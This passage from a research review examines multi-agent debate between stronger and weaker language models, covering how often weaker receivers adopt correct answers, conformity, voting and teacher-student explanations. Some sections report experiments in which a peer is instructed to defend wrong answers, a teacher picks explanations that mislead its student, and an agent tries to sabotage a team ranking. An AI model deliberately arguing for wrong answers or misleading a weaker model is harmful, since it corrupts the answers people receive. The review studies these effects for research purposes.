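The reason is that Gemma alone was right about twice as often as Qwen alone. Only Qwen was right in 10.7% of cases, and Gemma switched to the correct answer in 62.5% of them, which added 6.7 points. Only Gemma was right in 21.8% of cases, and it gave up its answer in 23.7% of those, which removed 5.2 points. These losses offset most of the gain, even though Gemma was more than twice as likely to follow Qwen to a right answer as away from one.

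Nilayam and colleagues use the word "gate" for the point where the gap turns positive. The main reason for caution about this word is that a weaker peer often knows something useful, and a receiver may well take it up. The gate describes the balance of help and harm, which depends on how selective the receiver is. If Gemma had given up its right answers 5% of the time instead of 24%, it would have had a net gain of more than five points from the same weaker peer.

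The MuSiQue test used one pair of models and one run. Nilayam and colleagues did not test a stronger peer on this kind of question, so all the evidence that gains grow with the gap in ability between models comes from mathematics, where a reader can check a solution step by step.

### The share of the gap that receivers closed

Over four revisions, the six receivers with a stronger peer closed very different shares of the gap. The table uses each receiver's best round. PGR is the uncorrected share, and the last column corrects it by subtracting the change in the receiver-only panel.

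| Receiver | Peer | Receiver alone | Peer alone | Receiver's best | PGR | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash | 75.8% | 79.6% | 82.2% | 167% | about 200% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | 75.9% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 128% | about 150% |
| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | 67.3% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | 87.1% | 91.9% | 91.5% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | 46.7% | 80.5% | 72.7% | 77% | 89% |
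| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | 37.7% | 61.0% | 43.5% | 25% | 38% |

Nilayam and colleagues describe their "gap closed" figures as corrected for revision, but the reported percentages match the uncorrected PGR. The correction mostly raises the share of the gap closed, because the receiver-only panels tended to lose accuracy. Choosing the best round after seeing the results slightly inflates all of these figures.

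The highest shares occur where the gaps are smallest. GPT-4.1's 167% is a gain of 6.4 points on a gap of 3.8, so a gain one point larger or smaller would change the share by about 26 percentage points. GPT-4.1 still scored higher than Gemini did alone, partly because each model solved problems the other missed. GPT-4.1 could therefore accept Gemini's corrections and keep some of its own right answers.

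Llama-70B gained the most accuracy in absolute terms but closed only about three quarters of the gap to its peer. Qwen-72B, which started 20 points higher than Llama-70B, matched the same peer. Qwen-7B nearly matched GPT-OSS-120B, rising from 59% to 79% over four revisions, compared with GPT-OSS-120B's solo accuracy of 80%.

However, a receiver can also earn a high PGR by adopting the answers of a peer that is usually right. Llama-8B closed 91% of its gap with Qwen-7B on GSM8K. It switched to a correct answer 79% of the time when only Qwen was right, but it also gave up its own correct answer 84% of the time when Qwen was wrong. That is close to following Qwen regardless of its answer. By contrast, Llama-70B accepted 71% of the useful corrections from GPT-OSS-120B and, in the few cases where it alone was right, never gave up its answer in the first exchange. These rates cannot show whether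 a receiver followed the argument or copied an answer that looked well supported.

Transfer failed most clearly with Llama-1B, which adopted only 10 of Gemma-2B's 56 corrections (17.9%). In the mixed panel, it scored 41.5% before reading any messages, a few points above its score in the receiver-only panel, and the exchange added only two points. Its PGR of 25% therefore mostly reflects the higher starting score. Llama-1B also abandoned 41% of its correct answers on questions that Gemma got wrong, although this figure is based on fewer than 20 cases. A model may need some minimum skill to tell a better solution from a worse one, but one small pairing is weak evidence for that.

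### One voice against two

Most of these receivers changed their minds while in the majority. Nilayam and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable continuation, so two copies of a receiver usually gave the same answer. A peer with the right answer therefore faced two agents who agreed on a wrong one. It still persuaded them in 60% to 80% of cases in most pairings, which would not have happened if the models had simply converged on the most common answer.

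Voting alone could not have delivered the same gain. In the panel of GPT-OSS-120B and two copies of Llama-70B, the majority was right on 45% of problems before discussion, since the two Llama copies could always outvote GPT-OSS-120B. After discussion, the majority was right on 73% in its best round. Among near-equal models, voting matches debate because right answers are already common in the panel. Here they were scarce, and messages let the one agent that had them share them with the others.

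*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with more capable models. The four different models in each team first answered each question independently, then discussed it freely for four rounds and voted. Each team answered 100 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
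| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 52% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14% | 28% | 29% |

The last row has the most uneven team. GPT-5 answered 29% of the questions correctly, and the other three models between 12.5% and 15%. A vote over the four models' first answers lost GPT-5's advantage, while discussion doubled the vote's score and brought the team to within one percentage point of GPT-5 alone.

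The advantage of discussion can disappear with a different kind of vote. Ferreira and colleagues ran panels with nearly the same makeup, two copies of a weaker model and one of a stronger. Over 15 such pairs of models, debate scored 79.8%, and a vote over nine independent answers from the same models in the same proportions scored 81.4%, a difference within the margin of error. They sampled the independent answers with some randomness, so the weaker model's wrong answers could differ from each other while the right ones agreed. In teams of three different models, replacing one of three weak members with a strong one raised accuracy by about 12 points under debate and 13 under voting. Discussion seems to do better than voting mainly when the weak models keep making the same mistake, because more votes from them only repeat it.

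### The ceiling at the strongest member

The team did not outperform its best member in any of the five rows of the last table. Nilayam and colleagues examined the same limit in the five panels for which they had complete records. For each panel, they took the best round of the majority, the peer inside the panel, and the peer in a panel of its own copies. The last column gives the share of problems on which at least one member was right.

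| Peer, with two receivers | Peer among its own copies | Peer inside the panel | Majority | Any member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, with Llama-70B | 81.1% | 80.4% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with GPT-4.1 | 80.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemini Flash, with GPT-4.1 | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4.1, with Gemini Flash | 75.9% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 87.4% |
| Gemma-2B, with Llama-1B | 61.0% | 61.0% | 48.0% | 71.0% |

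The majority never did better than the peer in the same panel, but the peer's own score can rise because it also reads the receivers' messages. The majority did better than the peer among its own copies in three of the five panels. In one of those three, the peer was easier to beat because it was GPT-4.1, the weaker of the panel's two models. The majority's lead over Gemini Flash, the stronger model in that panel, was about one point.

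A panel of two models can score slightly higher than its better member when the two are close in ability, but it scores lower than that member when they are far apart, by 8 points with Llama-70B and 13 with Llama-1B. Neither result looks like large-scale composition.

Choosing a correct answer whenever any member had one would have made accuracy 5 to 23 points higher than the majority's, but these answers were mostly lost in discussion. With Llama-70B, the majority ended up wrong on 13.4% of problems even though at least one member had started with the right answer. On 2.6%, the majority ended up right although no member had started right. Across the five panels, 3.6 to 30 correct answers were lost for every new one. The new ones could equally be real composition or ordinary successful revisions.

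Adding disagreement did not help either. Nilayam and colleagues gave three copies of Gemma-3-12B different instructions (to be careful, critical or concise) and different temperatures. This raised the share of problems that at least one copy solved from 67.8% to 70.0%. But the accuracy of the majority answer never rose above 63.7%, compared with 67.9% for three copies with identical instructions.

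### A ceiling in logic puzzles

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of task. In their puzzles, each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Three agents must work out who is who from the characters' statements. They debate one character at a time, and after each debate every agent revises its solution to the whole puzzle.

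Wu and colleagues found that the strength of the models mattered more than anything else they varied. Three copies of a strong model, GPT-5 nano, beat three copies of a weak one, GPT-4.1 mini, at every puzzle size. A team of three different strong models did best. For the weak team, changing the order of discussion, adding a second pass or showing the agents each other's confidence made almost no difference. They conclude that the strongest participant sets the limit on what a debate can achieve.

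Their results clearly support the claim that stronger teams do better. They give less direct support for a strict ceiling set by the best member, because they mainly compare teams with each other, not each team with its best member given the same number of attempts. A separate supervisor model, such as GPT-5, also chooses the answer when the agents cannot agree, so some of a team's accuracy may come from the supervisor.

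On puzzles with four characters, the majority had every role right in 17% of cases before the debates and 69% after. With eight characters, this rose from 3% to 36%. These gains are an upper limit on what the agents learned from each other, because agents that re-solve the puzzle after each character can also catch their own mistakes, and there is no same-model control to measure that effect.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often agents who started in a wrong majority ended with the right role. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 4%. These rates are lower than the reception figures for mathematics, partly because the dissenting agent could also be wrong, leaving no correct answer to accept. Even so, the model with the most to gain from correcting itself was the least likely to do so, and Llama-1B behaved the same way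 beside Gemma-2B.

### When both models gain

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) describe an apparent exception to the ceiling. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The questions cover correlations, the effects of interventions and, hardest of all, what would have happened if things had been different.

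One model, chosen at random, answered first. The other checked the answer for flaws, and the debate ended if the second model agreed. Otherwise, the first model could defend or change its answer, and the second could respond once more. The models failed to reach agreement on only 148 questions.

| | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all questions | 84.2% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, all questions | 78.0% | 87.5% |
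| Qwen3, hardest questions | 71.5% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, hardest questions | 67.9% | 80.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 started 6.1 points behind Qwen3 and gained 9.4 points from debate, a PGR of about 1.5. Transfer from Qwen3 alone can't account for this, since DeepSeek-R1 finished above Qwen3's starting score. Qwen3 also gained 5.3 points from debating the weaker model. When the two models disagreed, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it turned right answers into wrong ones.

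This resembles the pairing of GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash, where the gap was small and each model had knowledge that the other lacked. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so a pair that resolves its disagreements well can be more accurate than either member. That would be composition in a modest sense, because the pair chooses better among answers that its members already have.

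Some of the gains could also have come from a second look by any competent checker. Vamosi and Forkert did not test for this by running either model against a copy of itself. The messages give some reason to suspect it. In debate, 23% of DeepSeek-R1's responses were no more than 100 characters long, and some were only "yes" or "no". Qwen3 could not have learned much about causal reasoning from those, though a bare disagreement might have led it to check its work. CRAwDAD therefore shows that two comparable models can both end up more accurate than the better one was at the start, but it does not show that they combined their knowledge.

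### The cost of borrowing

Nilayam and colleagues compared five rounds of debate with a single call to the peer in nine pairings where the peer was stronger. These were the six in the first table and the three with Qwen-7B as the receiver on MATH-hard. The debates used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as the single call. The debate's majority answer beat the single call in only three of the nine pairings, even when the researchers chose its best round afterwards.

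A debate takes fifteen responses, but the ratio is much higher than fifteen, partly because a model must read two full solutions before each revision. Token counts overstate the difference in money when the receivers are cheap to run, but they also omit the delay from running five rounds one after another. The comparison also favors debate because the peer did not get the same budget to answer repeatedly and vote.

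Nilayam and colleagues argue that transfer should be compared with calling the stronger model or routing questions to it, and not only with a panel of weak models, even where rate limits, cost or partial access make transfer worthwhile. Their protocol suits those conditions poorly because the stronger model has to write five responses to every question. Stopping after the first exchange would require only one response and keep about four fifths of what Qwen-7B gained from GPT-OSS-120B, but that response would already provide the stronger model's answer.

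The benefit also depends on the peer being honest. Qwen-7B finished 21.4 points above the receiver-only panel with an honest GPT-OSS-120B, but 6.2 points below it when GPT-OSS-120B was instructed to defend wrong answers. This 27.6-point swing was the largest, and more than three quarters of it was the loss of the gain from the honest peer. Across the nine main pairings, receivers were 3.1 points below the receiver-only panel after one exchange with a peer instructed to defend wrong answers. Stronger peers raised corruption by 10.2 points on average and weaker ones by 0.4, although on MuSiQue, Gemma had lost 4.5 points by the fourth revision with the weaker Qwen-7B as its peer.

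## Mixed groups that lose accuracy by talking

In the matched panels, receivers gained from reading a more accurate peer. In other experiments with mixed groups, discussion sometimes made the group's answer worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) combined three models with very different accuracy on MMLU when answering alone: GPT-4o-mini (82.6%), Llama-3.1-8B (55.6%) and Mistral-7B (34.0%). The members of each three-model group answered independently and then revised their answers twice, following the protocol of Du and colleagues. Each group answered 100 questions per task, with five random seeds. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote before and after discussion, in percent.

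| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT, two Llamas | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT, two Mistrals | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistrals | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| Two Llamas, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| Three Llamas | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistrals | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

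All seven mixed groups that Wynn and colleagues tested lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, five lost accuracy on MMLU, and three did on GSM8K. Many of the changes are no larger than the standard errors, which are mostly two to three points, but the biggest losses are much larger.

The last two rows are same-model controls, and these groups also got worse on CommonsenseQA, so mixing can't be the main cause of the loss on that task. On MMLU, three Mistrals lost 9.2 points, while two Mistrals with a GPT lost 7.0. Replacing one of three Llamas with a GPT turned a loss of 3.8 points into a gain of 3.0. Replacing it with a Mistral made the change in accuracy 3.4 to 4.4 points worse on every task. A stronger third member mostly made discussion less harmful and a weaker one made it more harmful, though there are exceptions, such as the Llama with two Mistrals on MMLU.

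### What a falling vote leaves out

Wynn and colleagues scored the group's vote, not the weak members' own answers, and the vote can become less accurate even as the weak members improve. Suppose a strong agent answers questions 1 to 8 of a ten-question test correctly. One weak agent gets 1 to 4 right and the other gets 5 to 8, so the majority is right on eight questions. After discussion, both weak agents are right on questions 1 to 6 and agree on the same wrong answers to the rest. Each weak agent has improved from 40% to 60%, a PGR of 0.5, but the vote's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%.

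Something like this may have happened with one GPT and two Mistrals on GSM8K. A correct majority in that group needs at least one correct Mistral. Mistral alone solves 34.2% of the problems, so at least one of the two can be right on at most 68.4% of them. The group scored 90.2% before discussion, and the extra points can only have come from problems where all three answers differed and the tie-breaking rule picked GPT's. Because the starting score is mostly GPT's own, the Mistrals could learn a lot without raising the group's score.

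Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers. Across their groups, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the imbalance continued in the second revision. But these are shares of all answers, so they depend on how many were right to begin with. An agent that starts with 83 right answers and 17 wrong ones could correct a larger fraction of its wrong answers than it abandons of its right ones, and still make more harmful changes than helpful ones. The tendency to keep right answers didn't simply increase with ability. On GSM8K, the strongest and weakest models both gave them up far less often than Llama did.

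### Why models give up right answers

One explanation is conformity, in which a model changes its answer because the others agree on a different one. In the groups run by Wynn and colleagues, an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. That is consistent with conformity, but a right answer that no other agent gives is also more likely to be a lucky guess at a hard question. Experiments with scripted peers partly avoid this problem, because the researcher decides what the peers say.

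Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then asked again after showing each model statements from six invented peers, who named an answer without giving reasons. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers named the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six named the right one.

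The title's claim is based on a comparison with a third condition, in which the peers disagreed. There the models lost 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones, so unanimous peers raised the loss rate by 47.3 points but the correction rate by only 18.8. However, three of the six peers in that condition named the right answer, while the other three each named a different wrong one, so the baseline already included much of the possible benefit. Comparing the 62.9% loss rate directly with the 51.5% correction rate gives a milder imbalance, and some of that may arise because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

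The averages also combine models that behave very differently. Qwen2.5-7B switched to its peers' unanimous answer almost every time, losing 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B mostly kept its own answers, losing 18.4% of the right ones and correcting 5.0% of the wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral-7B changed about 44% of their answers even when all six peers replied that they weren't sure. Wynn and colleagues used the same Llama and a slightly earlier Mistral, so some of the losses in their groups may come just from asking unstable models to answer again.

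In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how many of their right answers the models abandoned for the peers' wrong one.

| What the model reads | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
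| Four wrong peers, answer only | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |
| Four wrong peers, claiming certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

Another proposed mechanism is persuasive wrong reasoning, but the third row supports it only weakly. Adding a short reason to the bare answer increased its effect by zero to three points, and claims of certainty backfired. But real debaters write out whole derivations, so a one-line reason is a poor test of how persuasive a long, wrong argument can be.

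There is better evidence that models agree without checking. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models gave up more right answers in the subjects where they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.92. Model size made no difference. The losses were largest on SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts that a model either remembers or doesn't. Lucky guesses inflate these numbers, so Hussain and Nielbo repeated the analysis on answers that a model had already kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. When four peers gave wrong answers, models still gave up 14.7% of those answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

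It isn't clear that social influence causes any of these losses. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested six models with prompts that asserted "The answer is X" without naming a source. When the asserted answer was wrong, the models changed 66.5% of their right answers to wrong ones, compared with 10.3% when the prompt just asked again. A correct assertion led them to fix 63.1% of their wrong answers. Attributing the assertion to an expert increased the harm, but most of the effect occurred without a source.

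A test by Wynn and colleagues is also evidence against the explanation that agents change their answers simply to agree. They told the agents that each right answer would earn a payoff and that their goal was to maximise the total. This instruction doesn't help a model that can't tell which answer is right, and the agents gave up right answers about as often as before, in many cases more often.

Weaker models can sway stronger ones. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) paired seven open models on three yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sarcasm. Each model read one dissenting peer's answer and explanation. How far it moved depended more on which model was reading than on which had written the explanation. When small and large models from the same family disagreed, the large ones had no consistent advantage. Gemma-27B gave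 the same answer in all ten repetitions for 99.95% of the sarcasm examples, yet it was the most easily swayed model. This is close to a worst case, because sarcasm leaves little to verify. In the matched mathematics panels, by contrast, honest peers left corruption about the same.

Nearly all of these models are small or a few generations old. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates among newer models, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, on 50 questions about political and social opinion. Their final answers matched their initial ones 92.2% to 96.6% of the time. Newer models may be harder to sway, but opinion questions have no right answer for a peer to demonstrate, so the result doesn't show how the same models would behave on mathematics.

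### Teams that average away their expert

Pappu and colleagues studied a different kind of loss, in which the group does worse than its best-informed member. In one of their tasks, an exercise from organisational psychology, a team that has crash-landed on the Moon must rank 15 items by usefulness. The team's error is the total distance between its ranking and NASA's. Four agents discussed the ranking for four rounds. Each group had four copies of GPT-4o-mini, four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, or two of each.

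Pappu and colleagues gave one agent NASA's reasoning about the items. Alone, that agent had an average error of about 15, but its team had an error of about 25. Telling the team which agent was the expert, and instructing everyone to adopt its ranking and avoid averaging, made no difference. When all four agents had NASA's reasoning, the team's error was 16. Discussion therefore did little harm unless the other three agents lacked that reasoning.

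The transcripts suggest that teams lost accuracy by compromising with their expert. In one, the expert refuses to move a portable heating unit up the list because the crew is on the sunlit side and the spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent agrees that these points are valid but proposes eighth place as a compromise. Across 30 Moon transcripts, teams that made more such compromises fell further behind their expert (a correlation of 0.55), and teams that deferred more stayed closer (−0.44). Larger teams also fell further behind. Compromising does have a benefit, since a team's result barely changed when one agent had instructions to sabotage the ranking.

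Compromise plausibly explains the loss of accuracy on ranking tasks, where agents can settle on a rank between third and ninth. It can't explain much about the groups Wynn and colleagues studied, because those groups answered multiple-choice questions, which have no answer halfway between B and D.

On question-answering benchmarks, discussion did better than a vote, but Pappu and colleagues emphasise that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the score they would get if the team were right whenever any member was right. These teams didn't know who the expert was. When the prompt named the best member for each question, the shortfall was 3.7% to 24.2%, and the teams beat their best single member on four of the five benchmarks, for example by 60% to 52% on SimpleQA. But picking the best member for each question required the answer key, so nobody could do this in practice.

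Telling a weak model which peer is stronger helps only as much as the label is accurate. Qu and colleagues gave some of their invented peers titles such as "research director". As the number of titled peers endorsing an answer rose from one to five, models switched to that answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong.

### Whether mixing helps at all

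A mixed group could still be worth having if it beat every group made from one model. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with open models of seven or eight billion weights. Under the debate protocol of Du and colleagues, the mixed group averaged 72.9% over three text benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and medicine. The best group of identical models also averaged 72.9%, and the worst averaged 63.6%. Under two other debate methods, the mixed group scored 0.7 and 3.8 points below the best identical group. On tasks that included images, the mixed group beat the best identical group under one method out of three.

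So mixing rarely beats choosing the best model. It may still help someone who doesn't know which model is best, since the mixed group under the standard protocol did about as well as the right choice and nine points better than the wrong one. But the models were similar in size, so the result may not apply to groups as uneven as one GPT and two Mistrals.

Li and colleagues also read 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced each other's mistaken assumptions. In 17, the right answer came up during the debate but the final selection missed it. The remaining 18 include debates that degenerated into repetition and debates where a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus. The conformity that Wynn and colleagues describe therefore accounted for a minority of the failures. But many of the 65 would presumably have failed without any discussion, so this breakdown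 can't show how much damage the discussion did.

### Prompts that make models more stubborn

The obvious remedy is to tell models to keep their answers when peers disagree. Hussain and Nielbo tested whether this makes models more selective about when they change an answer or just less likely to change any answer. They measured the share of right answers a model keeps when four peers are wrong, and the share of wrong answers it corrects when four peers are right, which is reception under a unanimous group. A useful remedy should raise at least one of these shares without lowering the other.

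Five prompts that asked for an immediate answer all failed this test. The strongest, which asked the model to reflect before settling on its answer, preserved 7.9 points of right answers on MMLU but lowered reception by 15.3 points. Hussain and Nielbo wrote another prompt to avoid this trade-off, asking the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name. It preserved 4.9 points and lowered reception by 10.7. When the two measures were plotted against each other, the results for the five prompts and for no prompt fell close to one downward line on each benchmark.

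The reflection prompt would do more harm than good for a weak model reading a strong one. In the panels of Llama-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, where only the peer was right in 38% of cases and only the receiver in 2%, the prompt's effects would lose the receivers about 5.8 points of accuracy and save them about 0.2. The balance looks much better for a strong model surrounded by weak ones, which suggests giving such instructions only to the strongest member, if it is known which one that is.

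Asking the model to work through the question step by step before answering did better in MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. It saved 7.2 points of right answers there and raised reception by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, it changed almost nothing. On GPQA, where these models seldom complete a correct derivation, it saved 4.7 points of right answers but lowered reception by 10.0. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a model needs independent evidence about the answer to improve on both measures. They expect a search or a software tool to provide this evidence more reliably than reasoning, but did not test it.

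Qu and colleagues also tried step-by-step reasoning, with less success. When the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, it cut the loss of right answers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it made models less willing to accept corrections. One likely reason is that the models wrote out their reasoning before they received the peers' answers, and that reasoning stayed in the conversation. If a model had reasoned its way to a wrong answer, its argument for that answer was still there when the correction arrived.

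### Controlling who reads whom

Another approach leaves the models' instructions alone and changes which messages they see. The simplest version lets agents sit out a round if they have nothing to add. When Pappu and colleagues tried this, accuracy rose from 63% to 71% on competition mathematics and from 28% to 31% on Humanity's Last Exam, but fell from 51% to 48% on SimpleQA. With 100 questions per benchmark, only the mathematics gain is large enough to take seriously.

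Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a controller called DEAR to decide who reads whom. It works between rounds:

1. A text encoder measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are.
2. A small network uses these similarities to choose which peers' responses each agent will read next.
3. A second network sets how much randomness each agent's next response will have.

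Both networks learn by trial and error from whether the debate ends in the right answer. The language models' own weights stay fixed.

With three copies of Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for voting. On four question-answering benchmarks, it scored 73.7%, compared with 65.5% for ordinary debate and 68.2% for voting. It used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate because agents read fewer messages. Its accuracy advantage over voting is much larger than those of the other debate methods here, but DEAR had training questions with known answers, which voting doesn't need.

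The controller seems to avoid the trade-off that limits prompts. On one mathematics benchmark, agents with a right answer joined a wrong majority in 18.3% of cases, down from 51.4% in ordinary debate, while agents with a wrong answer joined a right majority in 82.5%, up from 73.9%. How it does this is unclear, because the networks never receive the question and use only patterns of similarity between responses. Perhaps these patterns tend to differ between right and wrong majorities, because agents that reach the same right answer may reason more alike than agents that share a mistake. The controller also changes the randomness of the responses, so DEAR and ordinary debate produce different disagreements, and their rates are not strictly comparable.

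DEAR also helped mixed groups. With Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 57.3% under ordinary debate to 67.3% on GPQA Diamond, and from 66.0% to 77.3% on a hard version of GSM8K. With DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy rose by three to seven points on four difficult benchmarks. The mixed-group comparison includes neither a vote nor the strongest member answering alone, so DEAR may have recovered accuracy lost in ordinary debate without making these groups more accurate than their best model.

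## What a weaker model takes from a message

Reception rates in debate panels can't show whether a weak model followed a strong model's reasoning or copied its answer, because the strong model's message contains both. Better tests leave either the reasoning or the answer out of the message, or use questions that the strong model never discussed.

### Explanations without the answer

In an early experiment, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, had a "teacher" model give a "student" model, usually a weaker one, explanations but not answers. The student working alone wrote its own explanation of a question and then its answer. When it had help, it received the teacher's explanation instead and wrote only the answer.

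Two of the three tasks used explanations made up of relevant facts. StrategyQA, for example, is a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. One question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The sample explanation gives the number of children each man had and the fact that geneticists can trace some men's DNA to Genghis Khan. The reader has to conclude "yes". In GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, a full explanation would end in the answer, so the student saw only the first step.

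| Task | Student | Teacher | Student alone | With teacher's explanations | Teacher alone | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 58.5% | 63.0% | 68.1% | 0.46 |
| StrategyQA | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | 61.1% | 69.4% | 77.6% | 0.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 84.8% | 89.7% | 92.4% | 0.65 |
| GSM8K, first step only | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | 9.6% | 12.3% | 16.5% | 0.39 |

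The students closed roughly 40% to 65% of the gap without being shown the answer, but an explanation can give an answer away without stating it. One sample explanation is for a multiple-choice question from CommonsenseQA about what a person might see at the scene of a brutal killing. It dismisses "pleasure" and "cake" as absurd, so a reader could find the right option by elimination.

Saha and colleagues also had the stronger model answer from the weaker model's explanations. On StrategyQA, LLaMA-65B fell from 77.6% to 69.1% when it used LLaMA-7B's explanations, which is almost exactly what LLaMA-7B scored with LLaMA-65B's explanations. About half of the gap between the two models therefore depended on which one wrote the explanation, and the rest on which one answered the question. The explanation mattered more on CommonsenseQA, where Flan-T5-XL dropped to 85.2% with Flan-T5-Large's explanations,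 barely above Flan-T5-Large's own score.

These results show that a weak model can use an explanation, but not that it can judge one. The student wrote no reasoning of its own to compare with the teacher's, and it had no chance to object. The experiment also had no answer-only condition, so it can't show whether the explanation helped the student more than the answer alone would have.

### Choosing what to explain

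Explaining everything is wasteful if the student already knows some of the answers, and it can do harm where the teacher is wrong. Saha and colleagues therefore had the teacher rank the questions by how much its explanation would probably help:

expected utility = (student's expected confidence with the teacher's explanation) − (student's expected confidence with its own explanation)

Confidence here means the probability the student assigns to the correct answer. To estimate it, the teacher read a few examples of how the student had answered with and without help, then answered new questions as if it were the student. If the teacher predicts that the student's confidence will rise from 0.3 to 0.8, the utility is 0.5. If it predicts that the explanation will mislead the student, the utility is negative.

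When Flan-T5-XL taught Flan-T5-Large on StrategyQA, the student reached 71% accuracy if the teacher explained only the 40% of questions with the highest expected utility, and 63% if it explained every question. Explaining the fifth of questions with the lowest expected utility lowered overall accuracy by six points, so accuracy on those questions fell by about 30 points.

However, 71% is higher than the teacher's own score of 68%. The extra accuracy came from the answer key, because the teacher had the correct answers when it estimated the utilities and could withhold explanations that would mislead the student. Without the key, the teacher had to treat its own answers as correct. Explaining a fifth of the questions then raised the student's accuracy by up to two points, to within a point of the student's score with every question explained. LLaMA-65B, a more accurate teacher, raised LLaMA-7B's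 accuracy by up to five points, also without the key. So without an answer key, choosing well mainly lets the teacher write fewer explanations.

Tailoring the explanations to the student added little. Saha and colleagues showed the teacher examples of human explanations that had corrected the student's wrong answers, and asked for more like them. The student's best score rose from 71% to 72.6%. The gain with the LLaMA models was 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

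The teacher could also do harm. When it explained the questions with the lowest expected utility first, the student's accuracy fell to chance by the time it had explained 60% of them. The damage came from the choice of questions, which again required the answer key, and not from skilled deception. When the teacher imitated explanations containing false statements, the student scored only two points lower than with honest explanations. This result is weak reassurance, because a small model that was bad at lying may not be a good guide to a capable one that is good at it.

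### Gains on questions the teacher never explained

Saha and colleagues found the best evidence that a student can take more than an answer from its teacher, using a different set-up. The teacher, LLaMA-65B, explained two questions at a time over five rounds, and these worked examples were added to the prompt of the student, LLaMA-7B. The student then answered new questions without help. It had no answers to copy, because the teacher had written nothing about these questions, but its accuracy still rose from 55% to 61.6%.

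Examples with only a question and an answer produced much of this gain, however, raising accuracy from 55% to 59%. Explained examples led to accuracy up to four points higher than the same number of unexplained ones. LLaMA-7B's own explanations lowered its accuracy as more of them were added to the prompt, so the benefit depended on the quality of the steps, or on how often the examples ended in the right answer, and not just on seeing answers worked out in steps.

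The student probably learned a way of approaching these questions, such as recalling a fact about each person and then comparing the facts. It could hardly have learned the facts it needed, since each question requires different ones. In the earlier experiment, LLaMA-7B scored 61.1% with human-written examples in its prompt. The teacher's examples were about as good as those, so the student gained no more than a well-written prompt would have provided.

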